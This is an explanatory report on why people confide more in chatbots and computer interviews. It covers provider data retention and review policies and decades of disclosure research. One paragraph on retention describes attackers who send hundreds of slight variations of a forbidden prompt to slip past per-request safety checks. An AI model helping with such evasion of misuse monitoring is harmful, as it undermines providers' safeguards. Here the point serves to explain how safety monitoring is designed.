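# Why people disclose more to machines and what that implies for AI oversight

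## Self-disclosure and the record a chatbot keeps

Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in the UK who had used chatbots to help with their mental health. One of them, a 23-year-old man with depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder, had held things back from his therapist but felt freer with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, because he knew it would not judge him. A therapist remembers what a client says and may keep a page of notes, whereas OpenAI stores the exact text that users type in an ordinary chat, on its own servers or its contractors', for as long as they don't delete the chat.

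Psychologists call what the man did self-disclosure, which means telling another party something personal that they would not otherwise know. Much of it is harmless, such as naming a home town or a favourite film. This section concerns sensitive information, which people would normally keep from casual acquaintances, such as illness, sexual behaviour, drug use, crime or suicidal thoughts. People distort their answers about such things. Someone answering face to face will be tempted to understate how much they drink or overstate how often they vote. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias, and it depends on there being someone the person wants to impress.

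A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most now run on large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next. A disclosure asymmetry exists when people reveal more to a chatbot than to a person who asks the same thing in the same setting. The man's story does not meet this definition, because the setting changed along with the listener. A therapist works by appointment and asks many of the questions, while a ChatGPT user can type at any hour and picks the subject.

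### Saying more, saying it truthfully, feeling at ease

The claim that people open up to machines can mean that they say more, that what they say is more accurate, or that they feel better while saying it. Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose a man tells an interviewer that he has two drinks a day and tells a computer that he has six. He has disclosed more to the computer, but only an outside check, such as a blood test, could show whether he was more truthful. When the behaviour is embarrassing, it is reasonable to assume that the higher figure is closer to the truth, since few people invent a drinking problem. The assumption is weaker for a teenager who thinks six drinks sounds impressive, and weaker still for somebody who confesses to a murder to see how the chatbot will respond.

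Comfort is separate from both disclosure and truthfulness. A person can feel relaxed with a program and tell it nothing their friends don't already know, or feel sick while typing out something dreadful. Researchers can measure comfort by asking people how they felt, but to measure disclosure they need to count what people admitted, and to measure truthfulness they need to check whether it was true.

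What people tell a chatbot matters more once someone keeps a record of it. A provider (the company that runs a chatbot and holds its records) stores boasts, jokes, and questions asked on behalf of a friend just as it stores confessions.

### What happens to one message

Take a single sentence typed into a phone late at night: *I have been drinking before work.*

The phone encrypts a user's message before sending it to the provider. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also encrypts chats in storage. This protects them from anyone who intercepts the connection or steals a disk, but the provider still has access because its model must process the plain text to reply.

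The conversation log consists of what the user and the chatbot write, but OpenAI and Google collect more than this. Under its *US privacy policy* (May 2026), OpenAI also collects the IP address, device, time and general location of each message, along with the user's account details, including name, contact details and date of birth. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google collects the intermediate "thinking steps" that the model behind its Gemini chatbot produces on the way to an answer. Google also stores the user's location with the chat, but first blurs it to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users.

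Software then scans the log. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content on its platforms to prevent misuse and illegal activity. The usual tool is a classifier, software that labels a conversation, for example as showing signs of self-harm or planned violence. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps a chat for up to two years if its systems flag it as breaking the usage policy, and keeps the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic could therefore hold a score marking a conversation as a violation for several years after deleting the conversation, which would make the label rather hard to dispute.

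Some chats then reach a human reader. OpenAI gives four reasons for which its authorised staff, or contractors under a duty of confidentiality, may open a user's content:

- to investigate abuse or a security incident;
- to answer a request for support or fix a fault in the product;
- to handle legal matters;
- to improve its models, unless the user has opted out.

The company logs each access. Anthropic lists fewer exceptions for consumer accounts. By default, its employees cannot open a chat unless the user agreed to share it as feedback or the company is reviewing it to enforce its usage policy. Users can also let Anthropic train its models on their chats. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says the company removes the link to the user's ID before anyone reviews these chats. Google sends some Gemini chats to reviewers, and it also disconnects them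 from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors.

Cutting that link removes the name on the account but leaves any names in the text, and a person who confides that they drink before work may well mention where they work. Anthropic also uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive details, which should help, but a life story can identify someone even if a filter would catch none of its details.

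Google and OpenAI both warn users against sharing sensitive information. OpenAI tells users, "do not enter sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used." This is sound advice for someone drafting a cover letter, but it is little help to a person who came to the chatbot because they had something they could not say elsewhere.

### What deletion removes

The rules below apply to personal accounts. They come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the Anthropic and Google pages already named, and two pages on private modes: OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*.

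| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Stays until the user deletes it | Stays in the history; the user can delete it at any time | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| After the user deletes it | Gone from company systems within 30 days, with exceptions | Gone from company systems within 30 days, with exceptions | Chats that a reviewer has read stay for up to three years |
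| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days | 30 days | 72 hours |
| Longer-lived copies | De-identified chats; material under a security or legal hold | De-identified training data, up to five years; flagged chats, up to two years; feedback, five years | Feedback and the chats attached to it, up to three years |

For most chats, the first two rows probably cover everything. The exceptions matter because they affect the material a user would most want deleted. OpenAI cannot delete a chat on request once it has de-identified the chat and separated it from the account. Anthropic excludes a deleted chat from future training, but the chat remains part of any training run already under way and of any model already trained. Attachments can also remain after a chat is deleted. If a user uploads a letter with a diagnosis to ChatGPT and the file is saved to the account's library, deleting the chat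 does not delete the letter.

Courts can also override a deletion rule. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times and other plaintiffs demanded that the company retain consumer chats, though the users were not parties to the case. OpenAI called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and allowed only a small legal and security team to access the data it was holding.

A cautious person would first try a private mode, such as a temporary chat. These chats stay out of the user's history and the provider does not train on them, but it still has them. OpenAI may hold a copy of an unsaved temporary ChatGPT chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, even though the user cannot reopen it after leaving. Gemini's retention period is much shorter, at 72 hours, but Google still uses temporary chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers". Users who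 submit feedback with Gemini's history setting turned off also send up to 24 hours of earlier chats, which Google can keep for three years.

### Accounts that belong to an employer

On a work account, the provider can do less with a user's conversations and the employer can do more. OpenAI (2026) does not train on business customers' data by default, and customers on several of its plans decide how long it keeps their data. Google (2026) promises organisations that their content will not be reviewed by humans or used to train models outside their domain without permission. Their administrators can set the Gemini app to delete conversations after 3, 18 or 36 months, and the default is 18.

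Under OpenAI's policy, the same administrators can access their colleagues' content on a business account. OpenAI's large customers can retrieve even temporary chats for 30 days through a compliance tool. Anthropic includes incognito chats in the data that an organisation's account owner can export, and keeps them longer than 30 days if the organisation's retention policy requires it. If an employee uses an incognito chat on a work account to write about drinking before work, the chat does not appear in their own history, but their employer can still obtain it.

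Other customers bypass the chat apps and connect a provider's model to their own products through an API, which lets one company's software use another's. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the standard limit for storing this traffic, with the same longer periods for flagged material. Some businesses have negotiated zero data retention, which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes as the provider keeping neither the prompt nor the reply after it processes a request.

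In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring business customers who wanted its strongest models to accept 30 days of data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse shows up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and a system that examines each request alone and keeps no record of it will have trouble detecting the pattern. In August OpenAI previewed a system meant to find such patterns without retaining the data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this system with Anthropic's rule. By November Anthropic was offering eligible businesses a temporary return to zero retention for some of these models, according to its *Covered Models*.

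Anthropic's classifiers still scan every request as it arrives, even under zero retention. ConductAtlas, a site that captures companies' published terms, recorded in July 2026 that OpenAI also runs business data through automated classifiers. This bargaining did not concern people with personal accounts. Anthropic explained that the June rule changed nothing for them because the company already retained their chats.

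### The size of the record

More than a billion people now use AI. That figure doesn't measure how many confide in it, but if even one in a hundred told a chatbot one thing they would keep from an acquaintance, providers would hold at least ten million such admissions.

Personal agents, programs that carry out tasks through a user's accounts, also draw on material the user never typed. Gemini Spark, Google's agent, can use emails, files and pages from websites where the user is logged in. When ChatGPT uses data from a connected app, OpenAI keeps that data with the stored conversation until the user deletes the conversation, even if the user disconnects the app.

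Users have some idea that chatbots keep a record of what they disclose. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 people in the United States who relied on general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. One described "a feeling of complete lack of judgment or recourse for my honest thought". Another pointed out that anyone who logged into that participant's chatbots could find "all of my deepest fears and insecurities". The participants who knew most about how companies handle data were not consistently the most worried or the most careful. Vecchione and colleagues also note that the companies hold fuller records of these conversations than the users do.

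Overseeing AI systems and their use is difficult partly because people confide more when they feel that nobody is watching, yet what they confide is kept in a record that others can read. A provider that searches these records might find a user who is planning suicide or an attack on others. But it would also have to search the conversations of many people who are planning neither, and some of them may stop confiding when they learn of the search.

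## What surveys and clinics found when computers asked the questions

The evidence that people confide more in a machine goes back to 1965, when a man recovering from a heart attack at the University of Wisconsin agreed to let a computer question him about his allergies. Warner Slack, then a neurology resident, had written the program for the LINC, a small laboratory computer. In *Cyber medicine*, Slack (1998) recalled that the man laughed, and praised and criticised the machine out loud in terms that Slack thought the man would never have used to a doctor's face.

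Slack had only stepped back to watch, so the man was talking freely while a doctor could hear him. But he was giving his opinion of a computer program, which is quite different from revealing a secret.

A year later, a formal study, *A Computer-Based Medical-History System* (Slack, Hicks and colleagues, 1966), compared the allergy histories that the program took from 50 patients with those written by physicians. Patients answered each question by pressing one of four keys, and each answer determined the next question. The program did better than the physicians on patients' past history but gave less detail about their current asthma.

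A result like this can arise even if patients are no more candid with a computer. A doctor in a hurry skips questions or doesn't write down an answer, while a program asks every question and records every reply. *Computer interviewing of patients with epilepsy* (Chun, Van Cura and colleagues, 1976) found that the computer's histories resembled the doctors' in substance and detail. The computer generally collected more information, and it consistently recorded the symptoms that patients did not have. The researchers thought it might also get more accurate answers to potentially embarrassing questions.

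*Patient-Computer Dialogue* (Slack, 2000) reviewed several later clinical studies that asked directly about embarrassing subjects. Patients in treatment for alcoholism found it easier to report heavy drinking to a computer than to a psychiatrist, and other patients were more likely to tell a computer about impotence, a lost job or a suicide attempt. Slack's own group found that a computer interview of potential blood donors identified more HIV-related factors than the Red Cross's usual questionnaire and interview. At the Boston hospital where Slack later worked, more than 3,200 employees took a confidential health interview on a computer, and about half answered yes when the program asked whether they had sometimes wanted to tell it more than it asked.

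Greist, Klein and colleagues (1983), in *Clinical Computer Applications in Mental Health*, also concluded that psychiatric patients often preferred giving information to a computer, particularly on sensitive subjects. They made exceptions for some patients with severe organic brain disease, florid mania or antisocial personality disorder, whose answers were less dependable. Some of the interview programs let patients decide afterward how the clinic could use their answers. A patient could allow their use in treatment but not in research, or delete the whole interview.

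### Computers and suicide risk

In the early 1970s a team at Wisconsin tried computer interviews on 22 suicidal patients, who preferred the program to a physician. In a separate retrospective study, the computer predicted suicide attempts more accurately than clinicians. When researchers next compared a program of this kind with experienced clinicians, it was better at identifying the people who attempted suicide and slightly worse at identifying those who did not. One would expect the same pattern from a program that simply flagged more people as at risk.

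In *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire* (Levine, Ancil and Roberts, 1989), 102 patients hospitalized after deliberately harming themselves answered a computer's questions and then a psychiatrist's. The computer predicted suicidality better than the psychiatrist did. According to *Information and communication technology-based interventions for suicide prevention implemented in clinical settings*, a review of such tools, the data also suggested that patients would confide things to the computer that they might not tell the clinician.

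Better prediction is weak evidence of greater candour, though, because in both studies the computer could have done better even if patients had admitted no more to it than to a clinician. The Wisconsin program fed patients' answers into a mathematical model, and Greist and colleagues point out that such models have almost always predicted better than clinicians, in psychiatry and other fields. Levine and colleagues found that a patient's personality influenced the psychiatrist's view of the illness, and a questionnaire can't be biased in this way.

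Some clinics found almost no difference. In the pilot study for *A computer-based interview to identify HIV risk behaviors* (1994), 12 patients completed both a computer interview and one with a research assistant, and only 3 of the 180 pairs of answers disagreed. People who have just given one answer have a reason to repeat it, so this design tends to hide any effect. *Computerized and clinician assessment of depression and anxiety* (1994) covered 256 adults, most of them psychiatric outpatients. They were about as comfortable with the computer as with a clinician, but they thought the clinician was better at working out how they really felt.

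### Thirty-nine experiments pooled

Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. They gathered 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that compared a form on a computer with a face-to-face interview or a paper form. For each experiment they calculated an effect size, called d:

d = (average disclosure on the computer − average disclosure in the other format) ÷ spread of individual scores

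The spread is the standard deviation, and Weisband and Kiesler added a correction for small samples. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Their average d was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.39.

The table gives their main figures. Its last column shows each d as a percentage, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If computers made no difference, every percentage would be 50%.

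| Comparison | d | The average person at a computer disclosed more than this share of the other group |
|---|---|---|
| All 39 studies | 0.33 | 63% |
| Without six outliers | 0.21 | 58% |
| Computer against face-to-face interview | 0.62 | 73% |
| Computer against paper | 0.20 | 58% |
| Sensitive questions | 0.35 | 64% |
| Other questions | 0.16 | 56% |
| Alone at the computer | 0.26 | 60% |
| Other people present | 0.15 | 56% |

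The results of the 39 studies varied far more than chance would explain. Weisband and Kiesler had to remove six studies to get a set that roughly agreed, which lowered the average by more than a third. It is hard to say which average is better. Removing outliers keeps a few extreme results from driving the estimate. But those six studies may have been extreme because they asked about more painful subjects, in which case they should be included.

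The gap between interviews and paper is the most important result in the table. Computers drew more disclosure than face-to-face interviewers by 0.62, on 15 comparisons, but more than paper by only 0.20, on 30. The difference between sensitive and other questions was also well beyond chance. Many of the measures that Weisband and Kiesler counted as sensitive were psychiatric tests. The evidence about being alone is weaker, since a difference of that size could fairly easily arise by chance (p = 0.10).

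Medical and psychiatric patients showed a larger effect than students or other adults. Weisband and Kiesler had predicted this, reasoning that people whose lives depend on other people's decisions have more to fear from an admission. They also conceded that the reason might be that patients know less about computers.

The effect shrank over the years, although not steadily. It averaged 0.63 in studies from 1969 to 1982, 0.28 in those from 1983 to 1986, and 0.44 in those from 1987 to 1991. In the newest studies, from 1992 to 1994, it was significantly smaller than in the first and third periods. Earlier researchers had asked more sensitive questions and recruited more patients, but the decline remained when Weisband and Kiesler looked only at sensitive measures, or only at patients. Some of the early effect may have had little to do with trust, because early computer forms often prevented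 people from changing a hasty answer, which they could have erased on a paper form.

### Computer against paper

Replacing an interview with a computer questionnaire both removes the interviewer and adds a screen. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) isolated the effect of the screen by including only experiments in which people filled in the answers themselves, on paper or on a computer. It excluded attitudes and personality scales and counted only admissions of behaviors such as using cocaine, shoplifting, paying for sex or attempting suicide.

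A meta-analysis of surveys run from 1991 to 2010 made 460 comparisons between answers given on a computer and answers given on paper. It covered 48 samples with 125,672 people, most of them adolescents and young adults. In the pooled results, the share of people who admitted a behaviour on the computer was 1.19 times the share who admitted it on paper, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 1.3.

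If 10% of people admit to some behaviour on paper, multiplying by 1.19 predicts that 11.9% will admit to it on a computer, or about two more people in every hundred.

Gnambs and Kaspar call their measure an odds ratio, but the formula they print is a ratio of proportions. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 10% corresponds to odds of 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.111. Multiplying those odds by 1.19 gives 0.132, which corresponds to 11.7%. Multiplying the 10% directly gives 11.9%, so the two readings are practically the same for a behaviour that one person in ten admits. They differ more for common behaviours. If half of a group admits to drinking on paper, a ratio of proportions predicts 59.5% on the computer and an odds ratio predicts 54.3%.

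The ratio varied somewhat by topic. It was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for alcohol, tobacco and drugs. The ratios for delinquency (1.14) and for having been a victim of abuse or having attempted suicide (1.07) were consistent with no effect.

To measure how sensitive a question was, Gnambs and Kaspar used a large American survey of teenagers and compared how many skipped each question with how many answered yes. There were about 6 blanks for every 100 teenagers who admitted using marijuana, and 63 for every 100 who admitted using heroin. The computer's advantage grew with sensitivity. Their model of the American samples predicted a ratio of 1.63 for highly sensitive behaviours and 1.43 for less sensitive ones. It also predicted 1.61 for people who answered alone and 1.18 for people who answered in a group. Most of these ratios are well above 1.19 because the model uses 2008 as its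 reference year, when it estimated the computer's advantage to be well above average, so the differences between the ratios are more informative than their levels. Sexual abuse was highly sensitive by the same measure, but the computer's advantage there was much smaller than the model predicted.

Having other people nearby can reverse the effect. Beebe and colleagues (1998), in *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, asked 368 adolescents in Minnesota about drugs, sex, crime, self-harm and violence at home. Those who answered on paper reported more on most topics than those who used computers, and among the computer users, those who sat very close to other students reported least. An upright screen in a crowded computer room is easier for a neighbour to read than a sheet of paper on a desk.

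At the other extreme, Turner, Ku and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned 1,690 respondents in the 1995 National Survey of Adolescent Males to a paper questionnaire or to a computer that also read the questions aloud. Boys who used the computer were at least three times as likely to report sex with other males, injecting drugs, or sexual contact with people who inject drugs. The recorded voice could have helped boys who read poorly, but audio did not increase disclosure across the studies that Gnambs and Kaspar pooled.

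The effect did not disappear, despite the decline that Weisband and Kiesler saw. In the later data, the predicted ratio fell from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000, then rose to 1.19 by 2005. For their pooled figure, Gnambs and Kaspar excluded every survey that could link answers to a named person, because earlier research had found the computer's advantage only when people answered anonymously. This matters for chatbots because a chatbot account usually has a name or at least an email address attached to it.

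### Whether people were telling the truth

When the survey of adolescent boys came out, Education Week's *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior* (1998) quoted Rosalind Brannigan of Drug Strategies, a Washington policy group, as saying that if the findings were correct, the existing national statistics could all be underestimates and "we have more of a problem than we think we do". This assumes that the higher number is more accurate. Survey researchers mostly make the same assumption, which Gnambs and Kaspar describe as largely untested.

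The assumption has some support, since most errors seem to be toward denial. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) cite an estimate that 30 to 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreport it. *Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007), the review that supplied the estimate, concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is quite common and depends largely on whether the person has anything embarrassing to report and on the design of the survey.

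A handful of studies have checked respondents' answers against independent evidence, and Gnambs and Kaspar discuss three. Kreuter and colleagues asked university students about poor grades, compared the answers with the university's records, and found that students hid less in a web survey than in a telephone interview. Hewett and colleagues compared what people said about risky sex with whether they had a sexually transmitted infection. Answers given to a talking computer predicted infection better than those given to an interviewer. Van Griensven and colleagues tested for biological traces of drugs and found that computer answers matched the tests more closely than paper answers did.

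The studies of grades, infections and drug tests all favour the computer, but the first two compared it with a human interviewer, so the improvement may come entirely from the interviewer's absence. Only the drug-test evidence addresses whether people are more truthful with a computer than with paper, and it is a descriptive comparison from one project.

Gnambs and Kaspar contrast these results with the work of Lelkes and colleagues, who found that people who answered anonymously reported more undesirable behaviour, but less accurately. People who can't be held to their answers have less reason to lie, but also less reason to answer carefully.

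Careless or joking answers most distort the figures for rare behaviours, which were the ones that tripled among the boys. Suppose 5 boys in 1,000 say on paper that they have injected drugs. If another 10 in every 1,000 press the wrong key on a computer, or say yes as a joke, the computer's figure triples without anybody having become more honest. The same 10 boys would hardly change the figure for drinking. Random assignment shows that the computer caused the extra reports, but not whether they were true. They could still be true. A teenager in 1995 had strong reasons to hide having sex with other boys, so the higher figure on that question is quite likely the better one. But a tripling of something very rare needs an outside check more than a rise of a fifth in something common.

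Even if every extra admission is true, people still hide a great deal from computers. If 50 of 100 drug users admit their use on paper, a ratio of 1.19 would raise that to between 54 and 60 on a computer, depending on how the ratio should be read, and at least 40 would still deny it.

### How much of the gain comes from removing the interviewer

Tourangeau and Yan estimated the effect of the interviewer separately from that of the computer. In the median of seven studies, people reported illicit drug use 1.3 times as often when they filled in the answers themselves as when an interviewer recorded them. Switching from paper to computer gave a ratio of 1.08, based on ten samples that covered attitudes and personality scales as well as behaviours. Gnambs and Kaspar, who collected a larger set of behaviours, found a ratio of 1.19 for the same switch.

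Combining these ratios gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. If 10% of people admit drug use to an interviewer, about 13% should admit it on paper, and 14% (using the lower ratio) or 15.5% (using the higher one) should admit it on a computer. Removing the interviewer therefore accounts for 3 points of a total gain of 4 or 5.5.

In the older meta-analysis, Weisband and Kiesler found an effect of 0.62 when a computer replaced an interviewer and 0.20 when it replaced a paper form. A similar subtraction attributes about 0.42, or two-thirds of the total, to the interviewer. All these calculations mix results from different people, topics and decades. Only 6 of the 39 studies compared a computer with both an interviewer and a paper form, so this one mostly combines results from experiments that had little else in common.

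"Removing the interviewer" here means that nobody takes down the answers, though someone else may be in the room. In most of the samples that Gnambs and Kaspar pooled, a supervisor stayed with the respondents. This made no clear difference to the computer's advantage, but the presence of other respondents did.

On each of these estimates, more than half of the gain comes from removing the person who hears the answers, and between a quarter and a little under half comes from the computer itself. The computer's share is also less stable. By 2000 it had dropped to about a third of its 1995 size, and it then partly recovered.

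## Why people tell a machine more

Removing the interviewer changes several things at once. Nobody is present to hear the answer as the respondent gives it, or to show disapproval or sympathy. Weisband and Kiesler found that people disclosed more to computers, but could only list explanations that others had suggested. People might forget that they have an audience, feel safe from criticism, or have the impression that their answers "disappear" into the computer.

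*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes the "mere presence" of another person from the "mere belief" that somebody is following and judging the answers at that moment, and distinguishes both from rapport, the sense of connection that a good listener creates. Most ways of asking questions combine these three factors. The table includes virtual humans, animated on-screen characters that hold a spoken interview.

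| Format | A person in the room | Respondent believes a person is following the answers | Something that reacts like a listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face interview | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interview over a computer link | No | Yes | Somewhat |
| Form filled in alone | No | No | No |
| Virtual human run by software | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual human with a known operator | No | Yes | Yes |

A fair test compares two formats that differ in only one feature. A virtual human run by software and one with a known operator differ only in what the respondent believes about who controls them, so comparing them isolates the effect of that belief. Comparing a form with a virtual human doesn't isolate the effect of rapport, because the virtual human also adds a voice and a face.

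### A person in the room

Gratch and colleagues cite an experiment by Joinson in which people disclosed more, and felt more anonymous, when they talked over a computer link from separate rooms than when they met face to face. The participants knew they were talking to a person, so a belief that they were talking to a machine can't explain the difference. But a link also changes how well people can see each other, so the other person's gaze, rather than their physical presence, may inhibit disclosure.

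In some drug surveys, an interviewer asks the questions in person, but the respondent writes the answers on a separate sheet that goes into a sealed envelope. According to Gratch and colleagues, people answer more honestly this way, even though they know somebody will open the envelope later. If another person's presence were the main obstacle to honesty, the envelope should have made little difference.

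### What people believe about who is watching

To test the effect of belief alone, Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. Each talked to SimSensei, a virtual human that conducted a health-screening interview aloud. It began with questions like "Where are you from originally?", moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended with cheerful topics, such as what the person was most proud of. It nodded, smiled, asked follow-up questions and offered sympathy.

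Before the interview, an experimenter gave each participant one of two explanations, chosen at random. Some heard that the character was software, which would recognise their speech and use equations to choose a reply. The others heard that it was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and pick its lines from a set of recordings. The experimenter promised both groups anonymity and told them that nobody else would be in the room.

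The explanation participants heard was often false. Whichever explanation they heard, some met a character controlled by hidden operators and others met one that was automatic. A participant could therefore believe that only a program was listening while a person listened from the next room. The operators were not supposed to know which explanation a participant had heard, and they used the same library of questions and reactions as the software.

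Afterwards the participants filled in questionnaires. One measured fear of negative evaluation, or how much they had worried during the interview that the interviewer would notice their shortcomings. Another measured impression management, the habit of describing oneself as better than anyone really is. Lower scores mean less fear and less impression management.

| Average score | Told it was a computer | Told it was a person | Really run by an operator | Really run by software |
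|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative evaluation | 16.54 | 18.61 | 17.19 | 17.95 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | 57.68 | 58.38 |
| Ease of use (out of 100) | 72.46 | 68.54 | 73.85 | 67.16 |

People who thought they were talking to software were less afraid (p = 0.03) and tried less to manage the impression they made (p = 0.05). Whether software or a human operator was actually in control made no significant difference to either score. This raises an awkward question about what to tell people who are being monitored. The system was harder to use when software controlled it, because the software made more mistakes than the operators, but those mistakes didn't make people more afraid.

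The difference was not significant, but the standard errors in the paper imply that the true effect of real automation on fear could be anything from a fall of about 1.1 points to a rise of about 2.6. The experiment therefore rules out a calming effect as large as the 2.07-point effect of believing in automation, but not a smaller one.

The paper also overstates its main result. It prints an effect size of d = 0.75 for fear, next to F(1,130) = 4.90, a statistic that compares the gap between groups with the variation inside them. For two groups of similar size, one can be worked out from the other:

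d ≈ 2 × √4.90 ÷ √130 ≈ 0.39

The 0.75 is probably a mistake, because the averages and standard errors in the paper also give about 0.39, and the same formula reproduces the printed effect sizes for ease of use. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who expected software was less afraid than about 65% of those who expected an operator, compared with 77% if d were 0.75.

The exclusions are a more serious problem. Gratch and colleagues dropped 21 sessions because the operator had learned what the participant believed. They also dropped everyone who contradicted the explanation when asked at the end who had controlled the character. That left 154 people, so by subtraction about 64 were dropped for the second reason. Nine system failures and 11 missing questionnaires reduced the fear analysis to 134 people, or 56% of those recruited.

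Excluding people based on what they believed afterwards can undo the random assignment. Someone who was told to expect an operator but felt relaxed might decide that it had been a computer after all, while someone who was told to expect software but felt uneasy might suspect a hidden watcher. Excluding such people would leave the nervous people in the operator group and the calm people in the software group, even if the explanations had no effect on anyone's nerves. Comparing everyone by the explanation they heard, whether or not they believed it, would avoid this problem, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

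Both scores also come from questionnaires, not from a count of what people disclosed. Gratch and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the impression-management scale is hard to fake because it measures its target indirectly. A journal version added observers' ratings of disclosure. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) summarises that version as showing that people gave more personal details when they thought the character was autonomous. The observers' ratings answer the complaint about questionnaires but not the one about exclusions. Some participants volunteered the same explanation. One who had heard about the operator said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

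### Whether a sympathetic listener helps

If people disclose more to a virtual human only because nobody is watching, they should disclose just as much on a plain anonymous form. Lucas and colleagues tested this with American service members, who have reasons to hide symptoms of post-traumatic stress. After a deployment, they complete an official health questionnaire that goes into their military medical record, and many fear losing a posting or a security clearance over a bad result.

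The first study took place in 2013 with 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan. Five were excluded because of technical failures. The other 24 answered three questions about symptoms (unwanted memories or nightmares, avoidance, and being constantly on guard) on the official form, on an anonymous computer version, and in conversation with a virtual human. Together they reported 6 symptoms on the official form (an average of 0.25 per person), 8 on the anonymous version (0.33) and 19 to the virtual human (0.79).

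The virtual human did significantly better than either form, but it also asked easier questions. The questions on the forms were about an experience "so frightening, horrible, or upsetting" that it had caused the symptom in the past month. The virtual human asked people to describe recent occasions when they had been "jumpy or easily startled", which many people without post-traumatic stress could do.

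In a second study, Lucas and colleagues used the virtual human's wording on the anonymous form as well. The 126 service members and veterans who completed both reported, on average, 1.21 symptoms to the virtual human and 1.05 on the form. This gap of 0.16 was smaller than the 0.46 in the first study and could fairly easily be chance (p = 0.08). The two studies also had different participants, so the new wording may not account for the whole drop.

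Two other problems remained. Everybody filled in the anonymous form before meeting the virtual human, so they had already had one chance to search their memories. Lucas and colleagues point out that some of the Colorado group completed the official form last and still reported least on it, but this doesn't rule out an order effect for the anonymous form, which always came first. The second problem was that people chose yes or no on the form but talked freely to the virtual human, and two coders then decided whether what they had said amounted to a yes. A man who would tick "no" might still describe a habit of leaving crowded places early, and a coder would count that as a yes.

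The extra symptoms in the larger study came entirely from people with low scores on a separate checklist for post-traumatic stress. They reported 0.53 symptoms to the virtual human and 0.17 on the form. People with high scores reported 1.92 to the virtual human and 1.95 on the form. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the virtual human might detect people whom ordinary screening misses because they hide their symptoms on paper. It might equally cause mild, everyday experiences to be counted as symptoms. Telling these apart would require a clinical diagnosis, which the study didn't include.

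Lucas and colleagues conclude that rapport increases disclosure beyond the effect of anonymity, but neither study varied rapport, so the data don't establish this. A better design compares two characters that differ only in how attentively they respond. In earlier experiments that Lucas and colleagues cite, characters that nodded and murmured at appropriate moments created more rapport than characters that did so at random, and this kind of rapport was associated with more disclosure. That is a reason to prefer an attentive virtual human to an inattentive one, but it is still unclear whether people disclose more to an attentive virtual human than on a blank form.

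### The face on the screen

Other experiments suggest that a virtual human can make people more guarded. *Social Presence in Web Surveys* (Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, 2001) describes one by Sproull and colleagues in which a computer conducted a career-counselling interview, either in text or through a computer-generated talking face. People who saw the face reported being less relaxed and less confident, and they presented themselves in a more positive light.

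Lind and colleagues, in *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?*, took more care to isolate the effect of the face. They assigned 235 respondents to a human interviewer, a recorded voice with no face, or one of two animated interviewers whose faces moved to different degrees. All four used the same person's voice, and the animated faces copied that person's movements. On most of the questions they compared, people disclosed more to the voice alone than to any interviewer with a face.

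Lind and colleagues compared the voice alone with the animated faces on ten questions where the voice and the human interviewer had already produced different answers, generally with more disclosure to the voice. Choosing those questions biases the comparison in favor of the voice. Some of its lead over the interviewer will have been due to chance, and the same chance results would also put it ahead of the animated faces.

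Pickard and Roster (2020), in *Using computer automated systems to conduct personal interviews*, reached the same result without relying on such a selection. They randomly assigned 158 students to answer open-ended, sensitive questions from a recorded voice, an animated character or a human, and trained judges scored how much each student disclosed. The students disclosed more to the voice than to the two interviewers with faces. The researchers found no significant difference between the animated character and the human, but with about 50 students in each group, they could have missed a small one.

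A still picture of a person doesn't seem to make people disclose less. Tourangeau and colleagues ran a web survey of 3,047 people in which some saw a photograph of a researcher with a friendly greeting and others saw only the study's logo. They counted up to seven embarrassing admissions per person, including cocaine use and not voting. The average was 3.27 with the logo, 3.21 with a man's picture and 3.31 with a woman's. Weisband and Kiesler mention an unpublished study in which a small picture of the interviewer also didn't inhibit people. Kang and Morie (2013) interviewed 294 people online, either in plain text or through a character with no facial expressions, and found no overall difference in how much people slanted their answers.

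Perhaps a face has to move or speak before people react as if it could judge them. That would reconcile most of these results, but it is an explanation after the fact. The experiments also differ in other ways. People in the web survey were at home with other things to attend to, while those who met talking faces were usually in a laboratory with little else to look at.

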